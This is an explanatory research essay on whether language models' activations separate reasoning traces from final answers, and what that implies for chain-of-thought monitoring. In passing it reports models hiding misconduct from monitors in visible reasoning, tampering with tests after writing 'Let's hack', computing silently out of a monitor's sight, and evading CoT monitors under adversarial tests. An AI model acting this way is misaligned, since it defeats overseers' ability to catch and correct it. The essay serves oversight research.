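# Whether language models represent reasoning text differently from other text, and what that means for chain-of-thought monitoring

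## What is being compared, and how activations are read

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate text before it answers. Given a hard algebra problem, it may write several thousand words of attempts, corrections and checks before a reply of a line or two. The intermediate text is called the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought (CoT), and the reply is called the *final answer*. Developers mostly hide the trace from users, but they read it, or have another model read it, for signs of error or misconduct. This practice is called chain-of-thought monitoring.

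Chain-of-thought monitoring assumes that the reasoning trace is related to how the model arrives at its answer. One way to check this is to examine the model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers it computes while reading or writing text. Researchers can test whether activations differ between reasoning text and other text. A difference could mean that the model handles reasoning as a distinct kind of activity, but it could also have a simpler cause, such as reasoning text containing the word "wait" unusually often.

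### One stream, two kinds of text

A language model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each based on all the text so far. The same weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves) produce both the reasoning trace and the answer, with no separate module for thinking. Only a few special tokens, called *role tags*, separate the two, and the model has learned to write them at the right points.

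OpenAI (2025) gives a complete example in its guide to the output format of gpt-oss, a pair of reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. The question is "What is 2 + 2?" and the output is 36 tokens long. Three tokens open a channel named "analysis". The next 18 are the trace, which restates the question and adds "Simple arithmetic. Provide answer." Six more tokens close that message and open a channel named "final", eight spell out "2 + 2 = 4.", and one ends the output. The digit 2 is the same vocabulary token, number 17, in both the trace and the answer, so any difference in how the model represents those 2s must come from the tokens before them.

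User messages and the output of tools, such as web pages, arrive in the same stream, each under its own tag. The software developer Armin Ronacher writes in *What Is Reasoning* (2026) that traces "really are just text" and that where they go is a learned convention. He describes older models that broke this convention when thinking was switched off, writing their reasoning into a command-line tool and sending it to an address that discards whatever it receives. Qwen3, a family of open models, has a thinking and a non-thinking mode in the same weights. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says a developer can prevent reasoning simply by inserting an empty thinking block at the start of the response, so that the model goes straight to the answer.

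Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero with a template that required reasoning between one pair of tags and an answer between another. They rewarded correct answers and correct format, but not the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and responses grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent, although the training did not reward its use. Because this happened as problem-solving improved, it is some evidence that "wait" accompanies real reasoning, but not that the word itself caused the improvement.

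The traces were also hard to read, and some mixed English with Chinese. The team therefore began training the successor, DeepSeek-R1, on thousands of examples of more conversational thinking. So the style of a trace is partly a design choice, and a developer can change it for reasons that have little to do with how the model solves problems.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things. Its attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and its feed-forward part transforms what is already there. Neither replaces the vector; each adds its result to it:

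$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \text{(what layer } l \text{ computes)}$$

This running sum is the *residual stream*, and an *activation* here means its value for one token at one layer. The 2 in the trace and the 2 in the answer can have different activations because attention may give each one information about the tag that came before it by the upper layers.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that both models have a residual stream of 2,880 numbers, with 24 layers in the smaller model and 36 in the larger. The smaller model writes more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem on a mathematics competition, so a single trace has about 480,000 activations, one per token per layer, or about 1.4 billion numbers. That is too many to inspect by eye, so researchers mostly use a few simple tools, all of which treat a property of the text as a *direction* in the space of activations.

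The commonest is the *linear probe*, a classifier that takes an activation $h$ and returns a probability that the token belongs to some class, say "reasoning". In its usual form it is a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{reasoning} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights, one for each of the 2,880 numbers, and $b$ is a constant. Training picks the values that make the known labels of the example texts as probable as possible. With that many weights, a probe can fit chance patterns in its training set, so researchers score it on texts that were not used in training. They often use AUROC, the chance that a random reasoning token scores above a random other token, where 0.5 is guessing. A good score means that a weighted sum can extract the information from the activations, but not that the model uses it. A bad score does not show that the information is absent.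 In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to read a model's eventual answer from its activations partway through its trace. Plain linear probes on single activations did little better than chance, while probes that pooled activations across many tokens succeeded.

A *difference-in-means direction* needs no training at all. One averages the activations over reasoning text, averages them over other text, and subtracts:

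$$d = \mu_{\text{reasoning}} - \mu_{\text{other}}$$

Classifying a new activation means projecting it onto $d$ (computing $h \cdot d / |d|$) and checking whether the result lies above the midpoint between the two averages. The method is robust and takes little compute, but everything that differs on average between the two sets of text ends up in $d$, including differences nobody intended.

*Sparse features* come from the opposite procedure, in which the labels enter only at the end. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the activation from that list:

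$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training penalises poor reconstruction and too many active entries. Each entry of $f$ is one feature, and researchers hope that many features will respond to something a person can name. To find "reasoning features", they look for features that are more active on reasoning text than on other text. The choice of texts matters here as much as it does for a probe, because a feature that responds only to the word "wait" would rank near the top.

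All of this is correlational, so researchers use *steering* to test for causes. While the model runs, they add a multiple of a direction $v$ to its activations, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$, and observe what the model writes. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the activations the opposite way, and researchers can also remove the component of $h$ along $v$. If the model starts to reason at length when they add the direction and stops when they remove it, then the direction influences reasoning behaviour, though it might represent only a habit of phrasing.

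### Label, style and process

"Does the model distinguish reasoning text from other text?" runs together at least three questions.

One question is whether the activations encode a passage's *label*, meaning the tag that marks it as reasoning. It would be surprising if they did not, since a model without that information could hardly switch from reasoning to addressing the user at the right point. The natural test is to put identical text under different tags and compare the activations.

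Another question is whether the activations reflect *style*, that is, whether a passage reads like reasoning. Traces have a recognisable style. They are clipped and hesitant, with frequent restatements of the question and many second thoughts. This can be tested by removing the tags, or by rewriting the passage in a different style while keeping its content.

The question about *process* is harder. It is whether the activations represent that a passage helps determine the answer, and such a passage needs no particular tag or tone. Suppose a model writes that 17 × 23 = 391 and uses the 391 two lines later. If changing the number to 381 changes the answer, the model was using that line. If the answer stays the same, the line may have had no effect, or the model may have recomputed the product, which is one reason this kind of test is less conclusive than it looks.

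The three are easy to confuse because they occur together in ordinary transcripts. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) point out in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that tags and style are perfectly correlated in conversation data, so a probe trained on such data learns a mixture of the two. They trained their own probes on identical text under different tags, but the probes still responded strongly to style.

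However, the label, the style and the process of reasoning do not always occur together. Qwen3's empty thinking block has the label but contains no text. The notes that Ronacher saw models send to a command-line tool may well have been process without the label. Boppana and colleagues found that on easy questions a model's final answer was often readable from its activations long before the trace stated it, which suggests that some passages have the label and style of reasoning but little of the process.

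### A two-number example

A good-looking result can mislead. Suppose activations had only two coordinates. The first responds to the word "wait", and the second responds when the model is holding an intermediate result it will need later. Reasoning text averages (2, 1) and answer text averages (0, 0).

The difference in means is (2, 1), which has length √5, about 2.236. The reasoning average scores 2.236 when projected onto the unit vector (2, 1)/√5, and the answer average scores 0, so the midpoint threshold is 1.118. If texts typically lie near the average for their type, the classifier labels nearly all of them correctly.

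An essay that contains "wait" but involves no computation sits at (2, 0) and scores 4/√5, or 1.79, so the classifier labels it as reasoning. When a model works something out without writing any of it down, its activation sits at (0, 1) and scores 1/√5, or 0.45, so the classifier misses the reasoning. Both mistakes occur because the direction gives the word twice the weight of the computation.

Training a probe instead would not help. On texts that lie at exactly (2, 1) and (0, 0), a probe that used only the first coordinate would be right every time, and so would one that used only the second, so the data give no reason to prefer either. It would help to compare the reasoning text with other text that contains "wait" just as often. The other text's average would then be (2, 0), the difference in means would be (0, 1), and the threshold would be 0.5.

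| Text | Position | Score on (2, 1)/√5, threshold 1.118 | Score on (0, 1), threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reasoning text | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 1 |
| Average answer text | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Essay containing "wait" | (2, 0) | 1.79 | 0 |
| Silent computation | (0, 1) | 0.45 | 1 |

The second direction gets all four right. Steering has the same weakness as the original comparison. Adding (2, 1) to the activations raises both coordinates, so if the model then solves more problems, we cannot tell which increase caused the improvement.

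Real activations are harder to interpret than those in the example. Researchers have no list of what each of the 2,880 coordinates responds to, and a single coordinate may respond to many things at once. "Wait" is also only the most obvious *surface cue*, meaning a word, format or style that accompanies reasoning without being reasoning. Matching the texts on one cue controls for that cue but not for the ones researchers haven't thought of.

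### What a monitor needs

A CoT monitor can get the label from the tags and the style from reading the text. But it relies on the text having been part of the process by which the model reached its answer or chose its action, and reading the text can't show this.

This is slightly too strong. If a model writes "Let's hack" and then tampers with a test, the words are useful to an overseer even if they didn't help cause the tampering, as long as such words reliably accompany it. Whether the text is part of the process behind the behavior matters much more when the trace looks harmless and the overseer wants to conclude that the model isn't misbehaving. That inference works only if any harmful reasoning would have had to appear in the text.

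*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper whose contributors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes the best-known case that chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring would often work. It defines a CoT monitor as an automated system that reads a model's trace, along with other relevant information, and flags suspicious or potentially harmful interactions. The operator can then block these, replace them with a safer action or review them. The paper gives two reasons why monitoring might work. Models tend to think out loud even when they could manage without it (*propensity*), and on hard enough tasks they have to (*necessity*).

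The argument for necessity comes from the architecture. While a model processes a token, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Later tokens can use that information, but not at a lower layer than the one where it arose. The model can return it to the lowest layers only by writing a token and reading it back in. A chain of dependent steps that is too long for the layers must therefore pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory. This is a good argument, but it shows only that *some* of the reasoning on a hard task must appear in the trace, not that the incriminating part must appear or that a person could understand it. For the claim that a person could understand it, Korbak and colleagues rely on the tendency of models trained on human language to keep using words in their ordinary senses.

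They also say that the opportunity is fragile. Reinforcement learning that rewards only outcomes does not reward a model for keeping its reasoning legible. Training directly on the content of traces may teach it to write traces that look good. Even training on final answers alone could have that effect, since the same weights produce both traces and answers. New architectures might also let models reason at length in vectors instead of words. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body, takes much the same view and recommends that developers measure monitorability and weigh it when they decide what to build and release.

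What to measure is less settled. The older concept is *faithfulness*, the degree to which a trace reflects the process that produced the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats monitorability as a more concrete alternative and proposes proxies for two aspects of it, legibility and coverage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring fails: the trace omits the information, contains it in a form nobody can follow, or states it clearly but the monitor still errs. Omission is the worst of these because even a better monitor could not find the information in the trace, though reading the activations might in principle catch the omission.

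Monitoring has become more important since 2025 because models increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) describe how models in use are now commonly monitored by another language model, which reviews their actions, their traces or both. They also found that many of the properties that make such review possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

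One of AISI's results bears on the argument from necessity. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models had managed at best about 6 minutes in the same test. Long enough chains of reasoning must still pass through the text, but the length at which this becomes necessary has increased, and the silent computation at (0, 1) is no longer a marginal case.

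Some overseers already read activations as well as words. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for the company's internal traffic, with activation probes at the bottom and a model-based reviewer above them. These probes can make the same two mistakes as the classifier in the toy example, and the mistakes are much harder to spot in several thousand dimensions.

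## Differences visible in the text and behaviour alone

If a probe can distinguish reasoning from answers 90% of the time, whether that is interesting depends on how often a classifier that sees only the words can do the same. In ordinary transcripts, reasoning is easy to identify by its length alone, so a useful comparison needs texts that are more alike.

### Reasoning in two places

*The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* (2026) compares the thinking of six open and proprietary models with reasoning that the researchers elicited in the same models' visible output. The two differ in a few recurring features: self-talk, verification, backtracking to explore another approach, signposting of the structure, and planning of the response itself. For some models, one or two of these features are often enough to tell the texts apart with more than 90%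 accuracy.

For those models, a probe that scores 90% may detect nothing that a careful reader would miss. The text-only baseline should also get as much text as the probe does. An activation late in a trace can carry information from every earlier token, so a probe on a single activation, such as one at the end-of-thinking tag, may in effect have access to the whole passage. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues found that simple word-frequency classifiers ranked with probes as the best methods on a set of trace-reading tasks.

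Classifiers trained on the other models did poorly on Anthropic's Claude models, which suggests that reasoning text doesn't share one style across all models. Each developer's training probably gives traces a distinct style, as DeepSeek's did when it taught R1 to think more conversationally.

Stylistic habits don't fully explain how reasoning text differs from other text. The two differ more on harder datasets and when the reasoning materially changes the final answer. Some of the distinctive wording therefore seems to accompany real work on the problem, although harder problems presumably also produce longer traces, with more room for reconsideration. On covert tasks, models with information about a monitor hide misconduct better in visible reasoning than in their thinking.

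Traces and answers also differ in the purpose of their steps. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2026) had seven open models solve 3,138 mathematics problems. Llama-3.3-70B then split the text into steps and assigned each step to one of the six categories in Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme used in education: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating or creating. Its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on 1,633 steps (a kappa of about 0.91 with each, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

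In the traces, 34% of steps applied a procedure, 21% interpreted something and 19% evaluated earlier work. In the answers, applying and remembering made up nearly three quarters of the steps, and evaluating fell to 5%. This is about what one would expect from a write-up of a finished solution, but it means a probe trained to tell traces from answers could score well by detecting whether the text evaluates earlier work.

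Such a probe would also depend on which part of the trace its examples came from. Traces typically begin with recall and interpretation, then move on to calculation, with checking increasing towards the end. Answers are also mostly calculation, so the middle of a trace probably resembles an answer more than the end does.

The models' reasoning traces differ considerably. Evaluation makes up 9% of the steps in one distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 26% in one of the Qwen3 models. Unlike the others, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning often ends a trace by repeating its intended answer and the format it will use, such as "I'll produce answer with final line: The answer is 540." Removing its system prompt barely changed this, so the pattern seems to come from training. A probe fitted to one of these models might be detecting a pattern that another model lacks.

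### Reasoning with the thinking switched off

An empty thinking block, meant to make a hybrid model such as Qwen3 go straight to its answer, only partly works. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B on AIME24, a set of hard problems from a 2024 American school competition. With thinking on, the model wrote 11,394 tokens on average and got 63% right. With thinking off, it still wrote 4,062 tokens and got 24% right. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode, wrote 1,729 tokens and got 7% right.

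The leaked text does not look much like a reasoning trace. Across all its AIME24 responses, Qwen3-8B used "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and similar words 12,184 times with thinking on and 184 times with it off. Adjusting for length and assuming equal numbers of responses, these words were about one twenty-fourth as frequent with thinking off. Switching thinking off removed most of this style but much less of the reasoning. When gpt-oss-20b judged a set of non-thinking outputs from the same model and benchmark, it found reasoning in 98% of them.

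Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, looked for the same thing in six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They asked a judge model whether any text before the final answer contained an inference, such as a calculation or an elimination of options. A restatement of the question did not count. The judge saw only the question and the text, and agreed with human annotators on 98.8% of the yes-or-no decisions.

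With thinking off or at its minimum, the models wrote out an inference in 5% of responses to yes/no questions, 46% of responses to multiple-choice questions and 99.7% of responses to open-ended mathematics problems. Telling the models to answer directly "without any reasoning" reduced these rates to 0.1%, 5% and 62%. It also lowered accuracy on the open-ended problems by an average of about 15 percentage points across the five models whose thinking can be turned off completely.

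These question types come from different benchmarks, so Lei and colleagues also rewrote the same numerical questions in all three forms and gave them to Qwen3-32B. The rate of written inference was 37% for yes/no questions, 87% for multiple choice and 90% for open-ended questions. A yes/no question supplies a candidate answer to check, which seems to make a direct reply much easier.

In a harsher intervention, the researchers began the model's response with "The answer is" and an open answer box, so that it had to commit before working anything out. Across four models, accuracy on open-ended problems dropped from 84% to 33%. Part of this may reflect the unnatural starting point, and the scoring ignored any correction a model made afterwards. Still, a drop of 51 points is hard to explain if the steps models usually write in the response don't help them reach the answer. Evidently, some of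 the reasoning that overseers normally associate with the trace was happening in the visible text.

A likely cause of the leakage is that the same network has to learn both modes. In 2025, Wang and colleagues showed that training can reduce it. They used more direct-answer examples, took the examples for the two modes from different questions, and taught reasoning before introducing the switch. On MATH500, an easier set of competition problems, these changes cut the average non-thinking response from 1,085 tokens to 585, and the total number of reflection words from 5,917 to 522.

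The same group then tried to separate the modes inside the network. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives every layer two copies of its feed-forward part, one for each mode. A control token in the prompt selects one set of copies for the whole response, and during training only the selected set learns from that example. The modes share everything else, including attention. The group compared this design with an ordinary network, starting both from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and training them on the same 54,000 examples.

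On AIME24 with thinking off, the ordinary network used an average of 6.01 reflection words per answer and the split network 0.35. Average length fell from 8,665 tokens to 4,101, while accuracy rose from 35% to 45%. Accuracy with thinking on stayed at about 60%. Some of the interference therefore seems to come from the feed-forward weights. But the split network's answers were still much longer than needed to state a single integer. The remaining reasoning could come from the shared attention, or the model may need the text to solve the problems, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

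The second model family makes the result harder to interpret. The ordinary network built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already used almost no reflection words on AIME24. Splitting it raised non-thinking accuracy from 3% to 26% and lengthened responses from 1,037 to 1,329 tokens, so the improvement did not come from suppressing leaked self-talk.

A model evidently doesn't need a thinking region to reason at length. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the starting point of the Qwen3-4B comparison, was released without a thinking mode. Before any of the extra training, it scored 63% on AIME24 by writing 9,932 tokens of ordinary output per problem, which is about as good as the split network with thinking on.

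### Whether models can control the form of a trace

If a model produced traces and answers in the same way, one might expect it to follow instructions about both equally well. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six open reasoning models with 300 questions in mathematics, science and common sense. Each question came with one of six instructions, such as to use a particular language, stay under a word limit or write only in capitals. The instruction applied to the trace in one condition and, in the other, to reasoning the model had to write out in its visible response.

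The models complied with instructions 57.3% of the time in the visible response and 15.6% of the time in the trace. Every model scored zero on writing the trace in capitals or in JSON, a structured data format. They did much better at writing it in a requested language, and DeepSeek-R1 scored perfectly. The 15.6% may slightly overstate their compliance, because the researchers set the word limit so that about a fifth of traces would satisfy it without any instruction.

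This is a better comparison than trace against final answer, since both texts contain reasoning. The conditions are still not quite equal, because the model has already worked on the problem in the trace before it writes its visible reasoning, so it can focus more on the format. Writing in capitals while solving a problem is probably harder than copying out a solution in capitals.

Models seem to read instructions that they then don't follow in their reasoning. When DeepSeek-R1 was told to use fewer than five words while adding 10 and 5, it began its trace by noting that the user wanted fewer than five words, which already exceeded the limit. Models follow such instructions far more often in the visible response. To behave differently in the two regions, a model must have some internal information about which one it is in, but behaviour alone can't show whether that information comes from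 the tag, the style of the preceding text or its position.

Training can narrow the gap. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on 238 examples whose traces they had edited to obey the instructions, and compliance in the trace rose from 11% to 27%. With 953 examples it reached 44%, but accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 68%. The researchers attribute the drop to overfitting. Constraining the trace could also have interfered with the reasoning, but the experiment wasn't designed to distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the original 11% mostly reflected how the model had learned to write traces, and a few hundred examples were enough to change it.

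Poor control over the trace helps monitoring, because a model that can't keep its trace in lower case on request probably can't disguise it very well either. OpenAI therefore tracks *CoT controllability* with a test suite of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the trace, such as avoiding certain relevant keywords or adding a given word to each sentence. In its system card for the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 1.3% of traces about 5,000 tokens long, compared with 0.7% for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 0.4% for GPT-5.5.

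OpenAI fixes the length because long traces are harder to control, and a model could otherwise look more controllable just because its reasoning was shorter. Sol's increase in controllability held across all five source benchmarks. GPT-5.5 often discussed at length whether to obey a constraint on its reasoning channel, while Sol more often obeyed or failed with little comment. OpenAI had not yet found the cause of the change.

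Controllability increased much more in the next generation. The news site Forkast reports a score of 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, against 16.1% for Sol. These figures are not directly comparable with the 1.3% above, which covers only traces of one length. Forkast also reports that Astra uses *recurrent depth*, an architecture that passes activations through the same layers repeatedly, and that its traces are much less legible than Sol's. These changes may be connected, because a model that needs to do less of its computation through the text has more freedom in how it writes that text.

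OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that models of this class could evade the company's CoT monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. The company saw no sign of hidden reasoning encoded in ordinary-looking text, so it suggests that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the finding that short traces are the easiest to control.

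A large behavioural gap between reasoning traces and answers is weak evidence that models use separate mechanisms to produce them. The gap was wide in the open models of 2025, but a little fine-tuning reduced it, and Astra's score suggests it may not last.

### Whether training on answers changes the trace

Training that rewards only answers can change reasoning traces in two ways. The simpler is that, in reinforcement learning, a reward for the answer usually makes the whole response that led to it more likely, including the trace. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces grew longer during training. This would happen even if separate parts of the network wrote the trace and the answer, because the update applies directly to the trace.

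Training a model on its answers can also change its reasoning traces through shared weights. If a developer trained only on the answers, for instance to make them sound more confident, and the traces came to sound more confident too, that would be evidence that the model uses some of the same mechanisms to produce both. To isolate this effect, the developer has to train on the answers without giving the traces any credit.

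One comparison in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* comes close. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 80,000 examples each. One copy was trained only on responses with traces, one only on direct answers, and one on a five-to-four mixture of the two. All three learned by imitating text, and the direct answers had no traces attached, so those answers could affect the traces only through the weights. The MATH500 results follow, with reflection words counted over all responses.

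| Training data | Mode tested | Accuracy | Average tokens | Reflection words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces only | Thinking | 86.7% | 4,341 | 99,149 |
| Mixture | Thinking | 86.1% | 4,539 | 105,655 |
| Direct answers only | Non-thinking | 53.1% | 430 | 0 |
| Mixture | Non-thinking | 77.4% | 2,971 | 64,622 |

Replacing nearly half of the traces with direct answers hardly changed the model's output in thinking mode, but the remaining traces strongly affected its non-thinking mode. There, the model trained on the mixture wrote seven times as much as the one trained on direct answers alone and got many more problems right. Its non-thinking text also had almost the same density of reflection words as its thinking text, whereas those words nearly vanished in the leakage in the released Qwen3-8B. The model trained on the mixture therefore seems to have often written complete reasoning traces in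 non-thinking mode.

The effect almost disappeared on AIME24. The mixture model's non-thinking responses averaged 854 tokens, compared with 583 for the model trained on direct answers, and contained one reflection word in total. If models leak reasoning because the task requires it, this harder benchmark should have produced more leakage, as the results of Lei and colleagues would suggest. It produced far less, and the reason isn't clear.

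The traces' stability is also limited evidence. Length, accuracy and the frequency of "wait" are coarse measures. A trace can keep the same length and use "wait" just as often while omitting the sentence that would reveal misbehaviour. The direct answers here were ordinary mathematics, so they don't show whether a model that learns to give innocent-looking *answers* also starts to write innocent-looking traces while continuing to misbehave.

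Studies of reinforcement learning address that worry more directly, though they don't separate the effect of credit from that of shared weights. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes the earlier results as inconsistent because monitorability degraded in some experiments but not others. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) examines whether gains in monitorability are a by-product of better reasoning when models are trained with rewards that a program can check. It found a weak and variable relationship. Better performance in mathematics was associated with more monitorable traces in a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 but less monitorable ones in Qwen3-4B, while for code the relationship was positive.

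OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* is more reassuring. It finds that reinforcement learning at the scale then used for frontier models did not appear to degrade monitorability meaningfully, and that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. In almost every setting, monitors that read the trace also caught substantially more than those that read only actions and final outputs. But the models from other developers in that comparison were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small distilled DeepSeek model, so the frontier models it tested were well short of GPT-6 Astra.

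## Activations during reasoning and during answering

A simple way to look for an internal difference is to have a reasoning model answer questions and compare its activations on tokens before and after the end-of-thinking tag. A small case study did this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B further trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's outputs, including its reasoning traces.

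### A direction that separates trace from answer

The researchers gave the model 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 100 questions from each of several subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They sampled one response per question, stopping at 500 tokens for GSM8K and 1,025 for MMLU, and recorded every token's activation at all 32 layers. These caps probably skew the answer tokens somewhat toward questions that needed less reasoning, because a response cut off during its reasoning contributed reasoning tokens but no answer tokens.

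At each layer $l$ they computed the difference in means, $\delta^l = \mu^l_{\text{answer}} - \mu^l_{\text{reasoning}}$, which here points towards answering, and projected the activations onto $\hat\delta^l$, the same vector scaled to length 1. From around layer 5, the average projections of reasoning and answer tokens differ clearly, and the gap grows with depth. Neighbouring layers have similar directions, especially later in the network. The last layer is an exception, probably because its output feeds almost directly into the choice of the next token.

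The existence of a gap is not a finding in itself, because the method guarantees one:

$$\hat\delta \cdot \mu_{\text{answer}} - \hat\delta \cdot \mu_{\text{reasoning}} = |\delta|$$

The right-hand side is positive for any two sets of text whose averages differ, including the odd and even pages of a novel. The size of the gap matters only relative to the spread of individual tokens. Activations also tend to get larger with depth, which alone would widen the gap. The study reports average projections rather than a classifier's accuracy on new text, so it is hard to compare with probing studies.

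The projections near the end-of-thinking tag are more informative. The researchers aligned the responses at the tag and averaged the projection at each distance from it. At layers 5, 15 and 25, the average was negative throughout the reasoning and positive throughout the answer, and it changed sign at the tag. If the direction mainly tracked how far the response had got, the average would have changed gradually instead of abruptly. The change also comes before the model has written any of its answer, so it can't merely reflect the style of the last few sentences. It could still reflect the tag, or the style of what the model is about to write.

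### Three checks on the direction

Traces and answers use different words, so $\delta$ might only reflect which tokens are common in each. To test this, the researchers took the tokens that occurred in both regions. For each such token $t$, they averaged its mean activation in reasoning and its mean activation in answers, and subtracted the result from every occurrence of $t$. If $p_r(t)$ and $p_a(t)$ are the token's frequencies in the two regions, the new difference in means works out as

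$$\delta_{\text{norm}} = \sum_t \frac{p_r(t) + p_a(t)}{2}\,\big[\mu_{\text{answer}}(t) - \mu_{\text{reasoning}}(t)\big]$$

This check compares each token only with itself, such as the digit 2 in an answer with the digit 2 in a trace. On 100 GSM8K prompts, the normalised direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 with the original one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Word frequency therefore explains little of the original direction. But the check doesn't remove the effect of style, because a 2 that follows ten lines of reconsidering has a different context from a 2 in a tidy solution, and attention carries that context into the token's activation.

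An answer also normally follows a long reasoning trace. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) finds that in distilled R1 models, including this one, answer tokens attend substantially to the trace through certain heads in the middle layers. Answer activations could therefore differ from reasoning activations simply because there is a trace to attend to. To control for this, the researchers used the fact that the model sometimes leaves its thinking block empty and answers at once. They supplied the empty block themselves, collected the answers to 100 GSM8K prompts, and compared these with reasoning tokens from ordinary runs. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original.

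This is the most useful of the checks because it removes the trace and also makes the positions comparable, so both kinds of text now start just after the question. Without a trace, the model presumably has to do some of the arithmetic in the answer. If $\delta$ mainly separated working a problem out from reporting the result, this should have changed the direction a good deal, but it did not change much. However, a cosine of 0.86 leaves about a quarter of the squared length of each direction unshared (1 − 0.86² ≈ 0.26), and that part could easily include a component that tracks the work. Ordinary GSM8K answers also often repeat the calculation, so the two sets of answers may not have differed much in how much work they contained.

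The comparison across subjects gives less support to the idea of a single reasoning mode. When the researchers computed $\delta$ separately for each subject, the directions for the mathematical subjects were similar to each other, as were those for the other subjects, such as philosophy and US history, but the two groups did not align well. The lowest similarity between any two subjects was just above 0.32. That is far higher than chance would give for unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions, but it means the two directions share only about a tenth of their squared length.

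A direction that simply marked text as reasoning should be much the same for history as for algebra, and the researchers say they don't understand why the directions diverge. One possible reason is that the difference in means also captures how answers vary by subject. A mathematical answer tends to be a formatted derivation, while a history answer is a few sentences of prose and a letter. The directions do seem to have a common part, because activations along a single direction averaged over all the MMLU subjects still jumped at the tag in physics and in the miscellaneous category. For everything that follows, the researchers used only mathematical questions.

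### Whether the direction controls the mode

To find out whether $\delta$ influences what the model writes, the researchers needed a measure of how much the model "prefers" one kind of text. They took 300 new mathematical prompts and generated up to 100 tokens of reasoning for each in the normal way, plus up to 100 tokens of answer after an empty thinking block. They then swapped the two, placing the reasoning where an answer belonged and the answer inside an open thinking block. The model assigns a text a lower probability in the wrong place. Steering succeeds to the extent that it restores the probability:

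$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\log p_{\text{steered}} - \log p_{\text{swapped}}}{\log p_{\text{original}} - \log p_{\text{swapped}}}$$

For example, if a passage of reasoning had a log-probability of −100 in its own context and −200 when placed where the answer goes, steering that raised the second figure to −160 would close 40% of the gap.

Steering at a single layer closed at most around 0.4 of the gap when pushing the model from answering towards reasoning, and at most around 0.1 when pushing it the other way. These figures are generous, because the researchers tried a range of steering strengths at each layer and reported the one with the best average on the same prompts. The effect also varied between prompts. So $\delta$ has some causal influence on the text, but no single-layer version of it fully switches the model between reasoning and answering. The imbalance between the two directions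 is also hard to reconcile with a simple two-way toggle.

Steering at layers 15 to 19 together looked more effective. The model wrote exploratory, reasoning-like text in the answer region and answer-like lists inside the thinking tags. The evidence is a handful of examples rather than a measurement, but in these examples the style changed while the tags stayed in place, so $\delta$ seems to contain a good deal of information about style. These tests did not address whether the steered model also solved problems differently.

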